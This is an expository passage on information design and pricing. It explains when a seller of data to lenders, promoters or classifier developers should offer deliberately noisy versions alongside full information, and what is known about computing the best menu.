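The truth-telling condition must also cover a lender who picks a version meant for someone else and uses its messages differently from the person it was meant for. Bergemann and colleagues therefore write a separate inequality for every way of turning recommendations into actions. With two messages and two actions, as before, doing the opposite of what the report recommends never helps the lender, so the seller only has to check that a lender would not gain by buying the wrong version and either following it or ignoring it.

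These conditions rule out a good deal of noise. *Selling Information to a Competitor* (Falconer, Ratha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument, used here for the case where the buyer's success does the seller no harm and the paper's model reduces to the ordinary one. If a menu includes the report (0.8, 0.8) at some price, the seller can replace it with full information and charge 0.2 more. The intended buyer will be right 20 percentage points more often in either state, so he gains 0.2, which the higher price exactly offsets. No other buyer gains more than 0.2 from the change, so none has a new reason to switch to this version. The seller therefore earns 0.2 more on each sale of it.

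The same step turns (0.8, 0.3) into (1, 0.5). It works whenever a report makes errors in both states, and stops when one of the two probabilities reaches 1. A seller who knows the state should therefore add noise in only one state. She also needs at most two messages. If two messages lead the intended buyer to the same action, merging them does not reduce the version's value to him and cannot make it more useful to anyone else.

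### Two lenders who lean opposite ways

The simplest menu with a noisy version needs two types of lender. Suppose that half the lenders are optimists with p = 2/3, who lend by default, and half are sceptics with p = 1/6, who refuse by default. Full information is worth 1/3 to an optimist and 1/6 to a sceptic. At a price of 1/3 only the optimists buy, and at 1/6 everyone buys. Either way the seller earns an average of 1/6 per lender.

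The seller would like to keep charging the optimists 1/3 and sell the sceptics something cheaper. Sceptics already refuse every borrower, so the only useful thing she can tell them is that a borrower will repay. The experiment (x, 1) gives a good report on a fraction x of repayers and on no defaulters, so a good report proves that the borrower will repay. This experiment is worth x/6 to a sceptic, and she can charge him the full amount.

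An optimist values the same experiment at (2x − 1)/3, or at nothing if x is below one half, because its bad reports would also stop him from lending to some repayers. He prefers it at a price of x/6 to full information at 1/3 only if (2x − 1)/3 exceeds x/6, that is, when x exceeds 2/3. So the seller can raise x as far as 2/3 without making the optimist prefer this experiment to full information.

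The menu is therefore full information at 1/3 and the experiment (2/3, 1) at 1/9. Out of 100 applications, the sceptic expects about 17 repayers, and the experiment lets him find 11 of them. With the same experiment, the optimist would avoid 33 bad loans but turn away 22 good borrowers, for a net gain of 11, which equals its price for 100 applications. He buys full information instead. The seller earns (1/3 + 1/9)/2 = 2/9, a third more than with any single price.

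The seller has to add the right kind of noise. The table compares three noisy versions, each worth 1/9 to a sceptic, and shows what an optimist would gain by buying each one at a price of 1/9.

| Version | Worth to sceptic (p = 1/6) | Worth to optimist (p = 2/3) | Optimist's gain at price 1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 1) | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| (17/18, 17/18) | 1/9 | 5/18 | 1/6 |
| (1, 14/15) | 1/9 | 14/45 | 1/5 |

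Symmetric noise lowers both valuations by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 1/6. Noise among defaulters is even worse, because the sceptic expects mostly defaulters and so loses far more than the optimist. The seller would have to cut the price of full information by the amount in the last column to stop the optimist from switching.

The best menu leaves neither lender any rent, but the seller still gets 1/36 less than the full gain of 1/4. This shortfall is the value that sceptics would have placed on the repayers whose good reports she withholds. Cai and Velegkas note that a seller in this model generally cannot extract the full gain, and in this example her loss comes entirely from the noise.

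If a share s of buyers are optimists, the menu earns s/3 + (1 − s)/9, while selling full information to everyone at 1/6 earns 1/6. The single price earns more when s is below one quarter, because the seller then loses more by selling the many sceptics a third less information than she gains by charging the few optimists double. Replacing (2/3, 1) with a version (x, 1), where x is between 2/3 and 1, never beats both the menu and the single price of 1/6. Once x passes 2/3, the seller has to lower the price of full information, and her revenue is then linear in x up to x = 1, so one of the two ends is best. A single price of 1/3 is never best, because the menu earns the same from optimists and also earns 1/9 from each sceptic.

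Falconer and colleagues give the general formulas. Let h be the probability that the keener buyer, who leans towards A, assigns to state A, and let l be the probability that the other buyer, who leans towards B, assigns to it. The best noisy version is right in state A with probability (2h − 1)/(h − l), and a single price is better if the keener buyers make up less than l/h of the total. For beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3, the first formula gives 1, so the best version has no noise. Both buyers value full information at 0.3 and pay that.

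As h approaches one half, the formula gives a version with almost no information. An undecided lender values both kinds of correct message, so anything useful to the sceptic is even more useful to him. He would lose so little by accepting a poor version instead of a good one that the lower price tempts him. The seller can separate the two lenders only if the one who pays more also leans clearly one way.

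### Two lenders who lean the same way

If we replace the sceptics with lenders at p = 5/6, the new lenders are as sure of repayment as the sceptics were of default. Full information is therefore again worth 1/6 to them and 1/3 to the lenders at 2/3. The demand curve for full information stays the same, but the best menu changes.

Both types now lend without further information, so only reports that identify defaulters are useful to them. The experiment (1, y), which gives bad reports to a fraction y of defaulters, is worth y/6 to a lender at 5/6 and y/3 to a lender at 2/3. If the seller offers it at y/6, the lender at 2/3 can buy it and gain y/6. To sell him full information instead, she has to cut its price from 1/3 to 1/3 − y/6.

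With a share s of lenders at 2/3, revenue is

s(1/3 − y/6) + (1 − s)y/6 = s/3 + (1 − 2s)y/6.

This is linear in y. If s is below one half, the seller sets y = 1 and sells everyone full information at 1/6. If s is above one half, she sets y = 0, charges 1/3 and sells nothing to the more confident lenders. At one half, every value of y earns 1/6. Noise in the other state does no better. It lowers the valuation of the lender at 5/6 more than that of the lender at 2/3, because he expects more repayers, and so widens the gap between their valuations.

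In the familiar result for ordinary goods, a cheaper, damaged version lowers both buyers' valuations by the same fraction, so the seller can do as well without it. A seller of information has more options when buyers need strong evidence about different states, as Huang and colleagues note.

### The best menu for any spread of beliefs

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's 2018 solution covers any distribution of beliefs. Huang and colleagues restate it for the matching problem and derive the exact menu, in which the seller offers full information and at most one noisy version.

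If there is a noisy version, we can label the states so that it is (x, 1), as in the example with the sceptics. Three numbers then determine everything else: x, the belief k at which lenders start to buy the noisy version, and the belief m at which they switch to full information.

- Lenders with beliefs between k and m buy (x, 1) at a price of xk.
- Lenders with beliefs between m and 1 − t buy full information at a price of t = xk + (1 − x)m.
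- Everyone else buys nothing.

The lender at k is just willing to buy the noisy version, and the lender at m is indifferent between the two. Revenue is

xk[F(m) − F(k)] + t[F(1 − t) − F(m)],

and the seller chooses k, m and x to make this as large as possible. In the two-type example k is 1/6, m is 2/3 and x is 2/3, so t is 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3, as before. The noisy version brings the buyer conclusive news of the state he thought less likely, and Zhong finds the same pattern when buyers have many actions to choose from, though the best menu then contains many versions instead of one.

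A condition on the whole menu restricts the price of full information. The condition depends on the value of a − b for the experiment that the menu assigns to each belief. This value is 0 for full information and x − 1 for the noisy version. It is −1 for a lender who buys nothing and refuses everyone, because he acts as if he had the experiment (0, 1), which always gives the signal "bad". It is +1 for a lender who buys nothing and lends to everyone.

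Now follow a buyer's final payoff, pa + (1 − p)b minus the price, as his belief rises from 0 to 1. While he stays with one version, the payoff changes at the rate a − b. Switching versions adds nothing at the moment of the switch, because he is then indifferent between them. A buyer with p = 0 is already certain, so his payoff is 1 and he pays nothing. The same is true at p = 1. The payoff therefore starts at 1 and ends at 1, and all the changes in between must cancel out:

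∫ [a(p) − b(p)] dp = 0, taken from p = 0 to p = 1.

Falconer and colleagues prove that, for one-sided experiments, a seller can find suitable prices exactly when this integral is zero and a − b never falls as p rises. The second requirement is standard for menus. A lender who is more confident of repayment cares more about accuracy among repayers.

A single price t satisfies the integral condition because it excludes a range of beliefs of length t at each end. The two ranges must be equally long, even if one contains most of the lenders and the other almost none, because the integral is not weighted by how many lenders hold each belief.

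### Why one price is not always enough

John Riley and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1983 that the seller of an ordinary good cannot earn more than she would by naming the best single price. Any menu that also offers a chance of receiving the good at a lower price is equivalent to choosing a single price at random. Its revenue is the average of what those prices would earn, so the best of them earns at least as much.

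Bergemann and colleagues explain why this reasoning fails for information. The value of information peaks at a kink, where the buyer is undecided, and falls on both sides. The seller therefore faces a participation condition at each end of the range of beliefs, while an ordinary seller faces only one.

Suppose the seller wants to charge sceptics less than optimists. She cannot post two prices for the same full report, since everyone would pay the lower one. But the menu above has the same effect on sceptics as charging them k with probability x and m with probability 1 − x. A sceptic whose belief lies between k and m would buy only at k, so he would get full information with probability x, worth xp to him, and pay xk on average. The noisy version gives him the same value at the same average price.

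An optimist cannot take advantage of that low price. To him, (x, 1) is worth less than a chance x of full information, because it interferes with loans he would have made correctly on his own. The integral condition requires only that the average price for sceptics, xk + (1 − x)m, match the price that optimists pay. In the two-type example, sceptics in effect face a price of 1/6 two-thirds of the time and a price of 2/3, at which none of them buys, the rest of the time, so the average is 1/3.

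Without the integral condition, the seller could charge the best price on each side and would not need to randomize. Because of the condition, she may have to compromise, and mixing two prices on one side can be better than changing the single price there. Huang and colleagues use a theorem by Gerhard Winkler to show that, because there is only one such condition, she needs at most one extra price, on one side only. She therefore needs at most one noisy version of the information.

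### When a single price is best

Splitting a price in two helps only if the average revenue from the two prices is higher than the revenue from the price in the middle. Economists test for this using *virtual values*, which Roger Myerson introduced for auctions in 1981. A buyer's virtual value is what the seller earns by serving him, minus the rent she must leave to other buyers as a result.

Consider lenders with a belief p below one half, and let f(p) be the density of lenders at that belief. Selling them a little more information brings in revenue in proportion to p f(p). It also leaves rent to every lender between p and one half, since each of them could buy the same thing and values it more. The net effect is

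p f(p) − [F(1/2) − F(p)].

For lenders above one half the expression is the mirror image, (1 − p)f(p) − [F(p) − F(1/2)]. If both of these rise steadily as beliefs move towards one half, splitting the price never pays. The seller's best menu is then full information at a single price t, which solves

F(1 − t) − F(t) = t[f(t) + f(1 − t)].

The left side is the share of lenders who buy, and so the gain from a slightly higher price. The right side is the revenue lost from lenders who drop out at the two ends. With uniform beliefs the condition becomes 1 − 2t = 2t, which again gives a price of 1/4 and also shows that no menu of noisy versions could beat it. Bergemann and colleagues list uniform, exponential and Gaussian distributions among those that pass a test of this kind. They also report that full information at one price is best when beliefs are spread symmetrically around one half. In that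 case the same price is best for both sceptics and optimists, so the seller does not need a noisy version to reconcile two different prices.

The method carries over to the seller with limited accuracy, at least when beliefs are uniform and her errors are symmetric. Every version she offers must be a garbling of her best report, (q, q). The virtual values shift but still rise steadily, so she should sell that report without added noise at the single price (2q − 1)/4. Falconer and colleagues leave open the general problem of a seller with noisy data.

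When a virtual value falls over some range, the seller has to "iron" it by replacing the falling stretch with a flat average, so every lender in that range gets the same version. Falconer and colleagues work through a density with one hump near p = 1/8 and another near 5/8, so that firm sceptics and mild optimists are both common. Under the best menu, the seller offers an experiment of about (0.78, 1) to lenders with beliefs from 0.22 to 0.38, and full information to those from 0.38 to 0.75. The two prices, from the formulas above, are about 0.17 and 0.25.

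### How much the noisy version earns

In that last example, offering the noisy version adds little revenue. The menu earns about 0.1253 per lender, 0.3% more than the 0.125 earned by the best single price. In the two-type example the difference was a third. The noisy version adds much more revenue when buyers fall into distinct groups with opposing beliefs than when beliefs vary gradually across buyers, because in the latter case its low price also attracts many lenders who would have paid for full information.

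Bergemann and colleagues prove that a menu of n versions earns at most n times as much as the best single price for full information. Suppose the menu has two versions. One of them must bring in at least half the revenue. If the seller instead offers only full information at that version's price, everyone who bought that version still buys, so she keeps at least half her revenue. With two states and two actions, the best menu needs at most two versions, so it earns at most twice as much as the best single price.

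Confident buyers can bring her close to that limit. Suppose that one lender in ten has p = 0.9 and the other nine have p = 0.01. Full information is worth 0.1 to the first and 0.01 to the rest, so a single price earns 0.01 whichever group she aims at. If she sells full information at 0.1 and the experiment (0.9, 1) at just under 0.009, she earns about 0.018. (The sums are small because everybody is nearly certain already.)

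With finitely many types, a seller can also compute the menu. Cai and Velegkas express the problem as a linear program and give an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the numbers of types, actions and states. But the program needs the distribution of beliefs as an input, which the seller may not know. Falconer and colleagues point out that learning it from sales is difficult, because what buyers choose depends on what she offers.

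A seller who offers only full information can try every price and learn how many buyers would pay it, but she can't learn which way their beliefs lean. In the example above, lenders at 2/3 and 1/6 buy at the same prices as lenders at 2/3 and 5/6. Yet if the two types in each pair are equally common, adding a noisy version raises her revenue from the first pair by a third and doesn't raise her revenue from the second. To find out which pair she is dealing with, she has to put a noisy version on sale and see who buys it.

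## How much a single price loses in richer decisions

With two states and two actions, selling full information at one price always earns at least half as much as the best menu. But most lenders can do more than grant or refuse a loan. They can lend a smaller sum, ask for security or charge a higher rate. Bergemann and colleagues show that these compromises can have a large effect on what the seller should offer, even though a lender who knew the state would never choose them.

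### A third action

Suppose lenders can also make a small secured loan, which earns 0.8 whether or not the borrower repays. A firm sceptic with p = 0.1 ignores this option because he earns 0.9 by refusing everyone. A mild sceptic with p = 0.4 would earn only 0.6 by refusing everyone, so he makes secured loans. Full information raises either lender's payoff to 1, so it is worth 0.1 to the firm sceptic and 0.2 to the mild one. Without secured loans, the mild sceptic would have paid up to 0.4.

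The table shows how much of this value each lender loses if he gets the noisy experiment (2/3, 1) instead.

| Lender | Full information | (2/3, 1) | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, with or without secured loans | 0.10 | 0.067 | one third |
| p = 0.4, without secured loans | 0.40 | 0.267 | one third |
| p = 0.4, with secured loans | 0.20 | 0.067 | two thirds |

If the two types are equally common and secured loans exist, the best single price earns 0.1 per lender. Offering full information at 0.2 and the noisy version at 0.067 raises revenue by a third, to 0.133 per lender. The mild sceptic gains nothing by switching to the noisy version. Without secured loans, he would gain 0.2 by switching, and offering a noisy version could not raise revenue, as with the earlier pair of lenders who leaned the same way.

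Noise among repayers reduces the value of information to a lender by p(1 − x), which is proportional to his belief p. With only two actions, a sceptic values full information at p, so every sceptic loses the same fraction, 1 − x. Adding a compromise action makes full information less valuable to the lenders who are least sure of themselves, but they lose as much to noise as before. They therefore lose a larger fraction of the value, and the seller can offer a cheap version that doesn't tempt them.

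### More actions, more versions

Without information, a lender's best payoff in the matching problem is a V-shaped function of his belief. Each extra action that is best for some beliefs adds a straight segment and a kink to this curve. The seller can design a version for each segment. If a segment falls at rate s, a lender who follows the experiment (1 − s, 1) expects a payoff of 1 − sp, which falls at the same rate. At the right price, his net payoff lies on the segment, so every lender there pays the version's full value to him. Full information at one price gives every buyer the same net payoff, so usually only the buyers at two beliefs are left with no rent.

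Bergemann and colleagues build their worst case from such segments. They choose m actions and a population in which the lenders on each segment value full information about twice as much as those on the segment before. Lenders with higher values are rarer, in just the proportion that gives the seller the same revenue from any single price. Adding a segment therefore increases the revenue a menu can earn but not the revenue from the best single price. Some lenders could do better by taking a compromise action after a message that recommends refusal, but the gain is tiny in this construction, and small discounts offset it. The menu's advantage over the single price grows in proportion to m.

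This also shows that the best menu must be long. A menu of k items earns at most k times as much as the best single price, so a menu that earns ten times as much must have at least ten items. The number of items in the best menu can therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of actions, even with only two states. Zhong also finds that the best menus contain many versions, and that they include more informative experiments when buyers' own signals are more informative.

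In the other direction, Bergemann and colleagues prove that the best menu earns at most 3m − 1 times as much as the single price. Their proof drops the constraints that stop a buyer from taking someone else's version and reinterpreting its messages. The easier problem reduces to linear programs with about three constraints per action. A linear program has a best solution with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints, so the easier problem needs at most 3m − 1 menu items. Nobody has shown that this limit holds for the original problem, and Bergemann and colleagues know of no other limit that depends only on m.

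### Three states

With three states, the loss can be large even if the buyer has only three actions. Suppose the buyer is a lender whose borrower may repay on time, repay late or default. Each outcome calls for a different decision, and the lender earns 1 for the right one. The lender's belief is now a point in a triangle instead of on a line. Bergemann and colleagues show that, with N buyer types, the best menu can earn at least on the order of N^(1/7) times as much as the best single price. Such a menu needs at least that many items, so no fixed limit on menu size holds for all populations.

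Bergemann and colleagues adapt a construction for ordinary goods from Hart and Nisan's *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods* (2013). It places a sequence of points on concentric circles, spaced so that the item designed for each point suits it better than any earlier item does. For the k-th point this advantage shrinks like k^(−6/7), slowly enough for the sum over N points to grow like N^(1/7). Bergemann and colleagues use only thin slices of the circles, where Hart and Nisan used whole ones, because a buyer of information can reinterpret messages meant for someone else. Doubling the resulting bound takes 128 times as many types.

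If the number of states is unlimited, the loss can be much greater. Suppose a traffic service has 111 customers in three groups, each interested in a different, unrelated road. A hundred commuters would pay 1 each, ten couriers would pay 10 each and one haulier would pay 100. If the service sells everything it knows at one price, it earns at most 111, by charging 1. If it sells information about each road separately, it earns 300. Li and colleagues prove that with n types of buyer, the best menu can earn arbitrarily close to n times as much as the best single price, but never more. In their example, the best menu captures the full value of the information without adding noise.

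### Worst cases and ordinary ones

A single price can earn many times less than the best menu only if buyers' valuations differ enormously. Let R be the most that a single price can earn per buyer, and suppose the highest valuation of full information is H times the lowest. The share of buyers willing to pay a price x is at most R/x, since otherwise that price would earn more than R. Adding up these shares over all prices gives the average valuation, which is therefore at most R(1 + ln H). No menu can earn more per buyer than the average valuation. If H is 100, the best menu earns at most 5.6 times as much as the best single price, however many states and actions there are. It can earn ten times as much only if H is above 8,000.

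The construction with m actions is far more extreme than that. With 30 actions, its least keen buyer gives state A a probability that begins with more than nine billion zeros after the decimal point, and the best single price earns exactly this amount. The menu earns a multiple of that amount, which is still almost nothing. For 30 actions, the constants in the two proofs only narrow the worst possible ratio to between 1.1 and 89. The theorem rules out a constant bound for all decisions, but it gives no reason to expect a large loss in an ordinary one.

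Bergemann and colleagues also give conditions under which a single price loses nothing when there are two states and any number of actions. The distribution of beliefs must pass the virtual-value test from the previous section over its whole range. The resulting price must also be low enough that lenders just indifferent to buying would take one of the two extreme actions without the information. Only the payoffs of the first two and last two actions matter for this condition, so the lender can have any number of further compromises in between.

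Suppose beliefs are uniform. If the secured loan earns 0.7, the best menu is still full information at a price of 1/4. The lenders who are indifferent at that price have beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4. The secured loan doesn't affect them, because without information they would refuse everyone or lend to everyone. If the secured loan earns 0.8, nobody will pay more than 0.2 for full information, and the best menu offers it at that price.

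For the three-state matching problem with beliefs spread uniformly over the triangle, the best menu is provably full information at a price of 1/3. Two thirds of buyers purchase it, and the seller earns 2/9 per buyer, which is 57% of the average value of full information across all buyers. The proof uses a second optimization problem, in which every solution gives an upper bound on the revenue of all possible menus, and one solution gives a bound of exactly 2/9. The same method can prove other menus optimal in matching problems, provided that someone first guesses the right menu.

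### Computing the best menu

A seller who can list the buyer's possible types can use Cai and Velegkas's linear program to choose the versions and prices that maximize her revenue. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. Here the unknowns are the price of each type's version and the probability that this version recommends each action in each state. Revenue is a weighted sum of the prices, and a buyer's payoff from following his own version is also linear in the unknowns, so the participation condition is a linear inequality.

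The truth-telling condition is more difficult, because it has to cover every way of responding to a version meant for someone else. With m actions and m messages there are m^m of these, so ten actions would require ten billion inequalities for each pair of types. Cai and Velegkas avoid this with a technique from earlier work on selling information through consulting. For each message k of the other version, they add an unknown zₖ and require

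zₖ ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ πᵢₖ uᵢⱼ for every action j.

The right side is the buyer's expected payoff from taking action j after message k, weighted by how likely the message is, so each zₖ is at least his weighted payoff from the best response to message k. The truth-telling condition then requires his net payoff from his own version to be at least the sum of the zₖ minus the price of the other version. This takes 101 inequalities per pair instead of ten billion. When the program applies them to a type and his own version, they also guarantee obedience. This keeps the whole program small enough to solve in polynomial time.

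Even a polynomial algorithm is too slow if there are too many actions to list. A driver crossing a city may have too many possible routes to list, but a navigation program can still find the fastest one for any belief about traffic. Cai and Velegkas call such a procedure a best response oracle. They show that, for a fixed number of states, an algorithm can use it to compute a menu within any chosen margin of the best revenue, in a time that does not depend on the number of actions. The algorithm merges messages that would lead to nearly the same belief and rounds the probabilities. This may tempt some buyers to switch to a cheaper version, so the algorithm reduces every price by a small percentage, which takes more off the expensive versions.

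Without such a procedure, earning even a fixed fraction of the best revenue can be NP-hard, as in a family of problems with two states and a single type that Cai and Velegkas describe. With one type, the best menu is full information at its full value, so the difficulty comes from finding the buyer's best action. Their program also assumes that each buyer takes only one item, and *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* shows that the computation becomes harder if he can combine several.

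### When there are too many states to list

A road network with 47 segments, each either clear or jammed, has about 140 trillion states, and Cai and Velegkas's program needs separate unknowns for each one. Li and colleagues avoid writing down the whole menu. Their buyers share a belief about the state and differ in their payoffs, and the sale works as follows:

1. The buyer reports his type.
2. The seller draws a sample of states at random from the shared belief and adds the true state to it.
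3. She solves the linear program as if these were the only states and all were equally likely.
4. She sends the message that the solution prescribes for the true state.

The buyer has no reason to lie about his type. From his point of view, the true state is drawn from the same distribution as the other sampled states, so on average he gets what the program's solution specifies for him. Under that solution, honesty is already his best choice. Li and colleagues show that this holds exactly, whereas earlier methods of this kind made honesty only approximately optimal.

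With n types and m actions, the seller comes within ε of the best revenue, with probability at least 1 − δ, if her sample size is on the order of

min(n²/ε², 1/ε⁴) × m log(mn/δ).

This formula includes the number of actions but not the number of states, so the method still needs a manageable list of routes.

The program sets the price as well as the message, and its sample includes the true state, so the price could reveal something about the state. Li and colleagues suggest running the program a second time with a random state in place of the true one and using the price from that run, which keeps the average price the same.

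Li and colleagues' traffic test used speeds from highway detectors in Los Angeles County between March and June 2012, on a network of 36 junctions and 47 segments. The buyers were simulated drivers with different origins and destinations. Because the recorded speeds formed a finite list of states, they could also solve the full program and use its revenue as the benchmark. They did not compare either result with the best single price, so the test does not show how much a single price would lose on real traffic.

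### Selling one figure from a large dataset

Li and colleagues get sharper results when the state is a list of d independent, normally distributed quantities, such as a customer's income and health, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Buyer i wants to estimate a weighted sum of these quantities, with weights θᵢ, and his penalty is the square of his error. Without data, his best estimate is zero and his expected penalty is ‖θᵢ‖², the sum of his squared weights. Full information removes this penalty, so it is worth ‖θᵢ‖² to him.

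The seller never needs to offer more than one figure per version, namely a weighted sum of the quantities, possibly with normally distributed noise added. If the weights are v and the noise has variance σ², this figure is worth

(v · θᵢ)² / (‖v‖² + σ²)

to buyer i. Li and colleagues compute the best menu with a semidefinite program, a relative of the linear program whose unknowns are matrices, in time polynomial in the number of types and in d.

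Suppose a bank cares only about income, with weights (1, 0), while an insurer cares equally about income and health, with weights (1, 1). The seller can offer the income figure at 1 and the sum of income and health at 2. The insurer values the income figure at exactly 1, so he gains nothing by switching to it, and the bank values the sum at only 0.5. Each buyer pays the full value of his information. Li and colleagues prove that the seller can collect everything in this way if and only if

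|θᵢ · θⱼ| ≤ ‖θᵢ‖² for every pair of types.

The condition fails if the insurer's weights double to (2, 2). Full information is worth 8 to him, but he values income alone at 4 and could buy it for 1. Adding random noise to the income figure would not help, because it lowers both buyers' valuations by the same fraction. The seller can instead offer the bank a different figure, twice the income minus the health. Both buyers value this at 0.8, so she can charge the bank 0.8 and the insurer the full 8. The figure contains no random error, but the health data in it act as noise for the bank and cancel part of what the insurer wants to know.

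Li and colleagues prove that when there are at least as many independent quantities as types, at least one of the best menus needs no random noise. For each type, the seller can find a combination of the data that is irrelevant to all the other types and mix it in where she would have added noise. They suggest that this explains why most products in real data markets contain little or no deliberate randomness, although the proof relies on normally distributed data and squared penalties. If the lender's credit bureau knows only whether the borrower will repay, it has no irrelevant data to mix in, so any noise in its report has to be random.

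## What the buyer may know that the seller does not

The lender with p = 0.7 has already studied his applicant, and his type is the belief he formed. Huang and colleagues contrast him with a lender who licenses records of past loans to improve the scoring model he will use on future applicants. This second lender knows how often his model makes each kind of mistake, but he doesn't know how it will score those applicants. His type is a source of data whose results he has not seen. In a third case, buyers have the same evidence about the state, and each privately knows his *stakes*, meaning what a right or wrong decision will earn him.

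The best menu depends on which of these the buyer is hiding. For private beliefs in the matching problem, the best menu contained full information and at most one noisy version. For data not yet seen, two recent models lead to opposite results. In one, the seller tailors a product to each buyer and takes the entire gain, while in the other she can do no better than a single price.

### Selling the correction

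*Selling supplemental information* describes a concert promoter who can buy data about his ticket customers and charge them different prices. Students make up 30% of the market and will pay $50, while professionals make up 70% and will pay $100. Without data, the promoter charges everyone $100 and earns an average of $70 per potential customer. If he could tell the groups apart, he would earn $85, so full information is worth $15 per potential customer to him.

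But half of all promoters already own data on who lives in a house and who lives in an apartment. These promoters charge people in houses $100, because 86% of them are professionals, and people in apartments $50, because 60% of them are students. This earns $73.40 per potential customer, and full information would add only $11.60. The data broker doesn't know which promoters own the housing data. If she offered only full information, she would have to charge $11.60, because she would lose half the market at $15.

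Suppose that the only married customers are students in houses and professionals in apartments. A promoter with housing data quotes exactly these customers the wrong price. If he adds civil-status data, he can switch to the other price for married customers and make no more mistakes. A promoter without housing data learns only that about 60% of married customers are professionals. He still charges everyone $100, so civil-status data are worth nothing to him. *Selling supplemental information* shows that the broker can therefore offer civil-status data at $11.60 and full information at $15. She earns $13.30 on average, and neither kind of promoter keeps any rent.

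The same method works for every decision between two actions, regardless of the number of states or how common each data source is. For each source, the seller offers a report that reads "switch" when the source would lead its owner to the wrong action and "keep" otherwise. She charges the owner the report's full value to him.

A buyer with a different source would not gain by buying this report. If he obeys it, he switches in the same cases as the intended buyer, but some of his switches overturn decisions that were already right. A correction in a given state is worth the same to both buyers, so the report is worth no more to him than its price. Doing the opposite of what it recommends is the same as first swapping his default action and then obeying. The swap leaves him no better off, and obeying still gains him no more than the price.

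Zhao (2024), in *Tailoring Data for Profit*, had already found conditions under which a seller can extract the full surplus from two types of buyer. In the simplest case, each buyer's source supplies what the other's lacks. If one promoter owned the housing data and another the civil-status data, the broker could sell the civil-status data to the first promoter, and the second would not pay for them because he already has them. More generally, Zhao requires a report that completes the better-informed buyer's knowledge and is worth at least as much to him as to the other buyer.

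With more than two actions, the seller can still take the entire gain in matching problems. Suppose a physician chooses among three treatments for three equally likely illnesses and earns 10 for the right one. Her own laboratory can identify the first illness but cannot tell the other two apart, so she treats the second whenever the first is ruled out. An outside laboratory can sell her a report that identifies the third illness when it is present and otherwise confirms her choice. The report is worth 10/3 to her, and the laboratory charges her that amount. A physician with no test, who treats everyone for the first illness, could use the same report to catch the third but would still miss the second. The report is therefore also worth 10/3 to him, and he gains nothing by buying it instead of the one designed for him, which corrects all his errors and costs 20/3.

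The method can fail when one wrong action is better than another. Suppose a firm has to build a small, medium or large plant before it knows whether demand will be low, medium or high, all equally likely. A small plant always earns 1. A medium plant earns 1.5 if demand is medium or high and nothing otherwise. A large plant earns 3 if demand is high and nothing otherwise.

One type of firm has a source that will reveal whether demand is high, so it needs help only in telling low demand from medium. That help is worth 1/6 to it. A firm without data values the same help at 1/4 or more, even if the seller makes the messages she sends under high demand as useless as she can. Some of those messages lead the firm without data to build a medium plant instead of a small one, which is still the wrong size but earns more. The seller must therefore leave that firm some rent or sell the better-informed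 firm a worse report.

### Selling data that cannot target the buyer's mistakes

Huang and colleagues also study buyers who know how good their data are but have not seen the results. They start with the matching problem and assume that both states are equally likely. A buyer's type is a pair (α, β), where α is the probability that the state is A and his own data mislead him, and β is the same probability for state B. Full information is worth α + β to him.

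They find that the best menu is full information at a single price, as long as the density of types does not fall too steeply as errors become more frequent. When both error probabilities double, the density must remain at least an eighth as high, and the corresponding limit must hold for every other multiple. If all possible pairs of error probabilities are equally likely, the condition holds and the best price is about 0.29. Two-thirds of buyers pay it, so the seller earns about 0.19 per buyer on average. A seller who could tailor a correction to each buyer would earn the full average value of 1/3.

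The proof relies on what Huang and colleagues call retuning, in which a buyer decides, before seeing his results, to ignore some of them. Consider buyers whose data are useless. One may plan to lend to everyone and another to refuse everyone, but each could freely adopt the other's plan, so the seller has to leave them all the same rent. Suppose this rent gives them a final payoff of 1 − p. A buyer with better data can throw his data away and copy them, so he must also end up with at least 1 − p. Selling full information at price p gives everyone who buys it exactly 1 − p. Under the condition on the density, leaving any buyer more than this minimum cannot raise revenue.

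A buyer who has already formed a belief about an applicant cannot choose to change it, so the seller can design a noisy version of the data that suits sceptics but not optimists. A lender buying data for future applicants can choose either default decision, so the seller can no longer rely on the difference between sceptics and optimists.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with companies that buy labelled data to improve their classifiers for harmful AI responses. Companies A and B both classify 70% of responses correctly, but A wrongly flags 20 of every 100 safe responses and misses 40 of every 100 harmful ones, while B wrongly flags 16 and misses 44. A third company, C, would pay at least 0.35 for full information. Companies like A make up 2.5% of the market, those like B 37.5%, and those like C 60%.

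If providers had to combine the new data with their own exactly as the seller prescribed, she could earn 0.31 with three versions:

| Intended buyer | False alarms corrected | Missed harmful responses corrected | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 0.10 |
| B | 55% | 100% | 0.26 |
| C | 100% | 100% | 0.35 |

But A could buy B's version and retune its classifier to flag nothing. A's only mistakes would then be harmful responses that it lets through, and B's version corrects all of them. A would classify everything correctly and have 0.74 left after paying, compared with 0.70 if it bought its own version. When providers can retune, the seller's best menu is full information at 0.30 for everyone, which earns 0.30.

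The comparison understates how unrealistic the first menu is. B's version identifies every harmful response, so the rest must be safe. B could use this version to eliminate all its errors too, without pretending to be another provider, but the prescribed rule requires it to keep flagging some of the safe responses. Huang and colleagues note that revenue already falls to 0.30 if the seller has to make the providers want to follow her rule.

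The single-price result extends to classifiers with more than two categories, as long as buyers' datasets share a clean component and differ in how errors contaminate it. One example is an image-recognition developer who buys expert labels to supplement labels from people who were guessing.

### Why the two answers differ

In both models the buyer pays before he sees his own data and may use the seller's messages however he likes. The important difference seems to be whether those messages can depend on the buyer's mistakes. Huang and colleagues assume that, given the state, the seller's data are independent of the buyer's. In *Selling supplemental information* the seller can choose any correlation between them.

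Suppose, for example, that half of all borrowers repay. Half of the lenders own a scoring model that is right 80% of the time, both for borrowers who repay and for those who don't. The other lenders have no data. Full information is worth 0.2 to a lender with the model and 0.5 to a lender without it, an average of 0.35.

If the credit bureau's data are independent of the model's errors, the seller should charge 0.5 and sell only to lenders without the model. This earns 0.25 on average, more than selling to everyone at 0.2. Adding a noisy version for lenders with the model doesn't help, because any version is worth at least two and a half times as much to the other lenders, who would switch to it unless she cut the price of full information.

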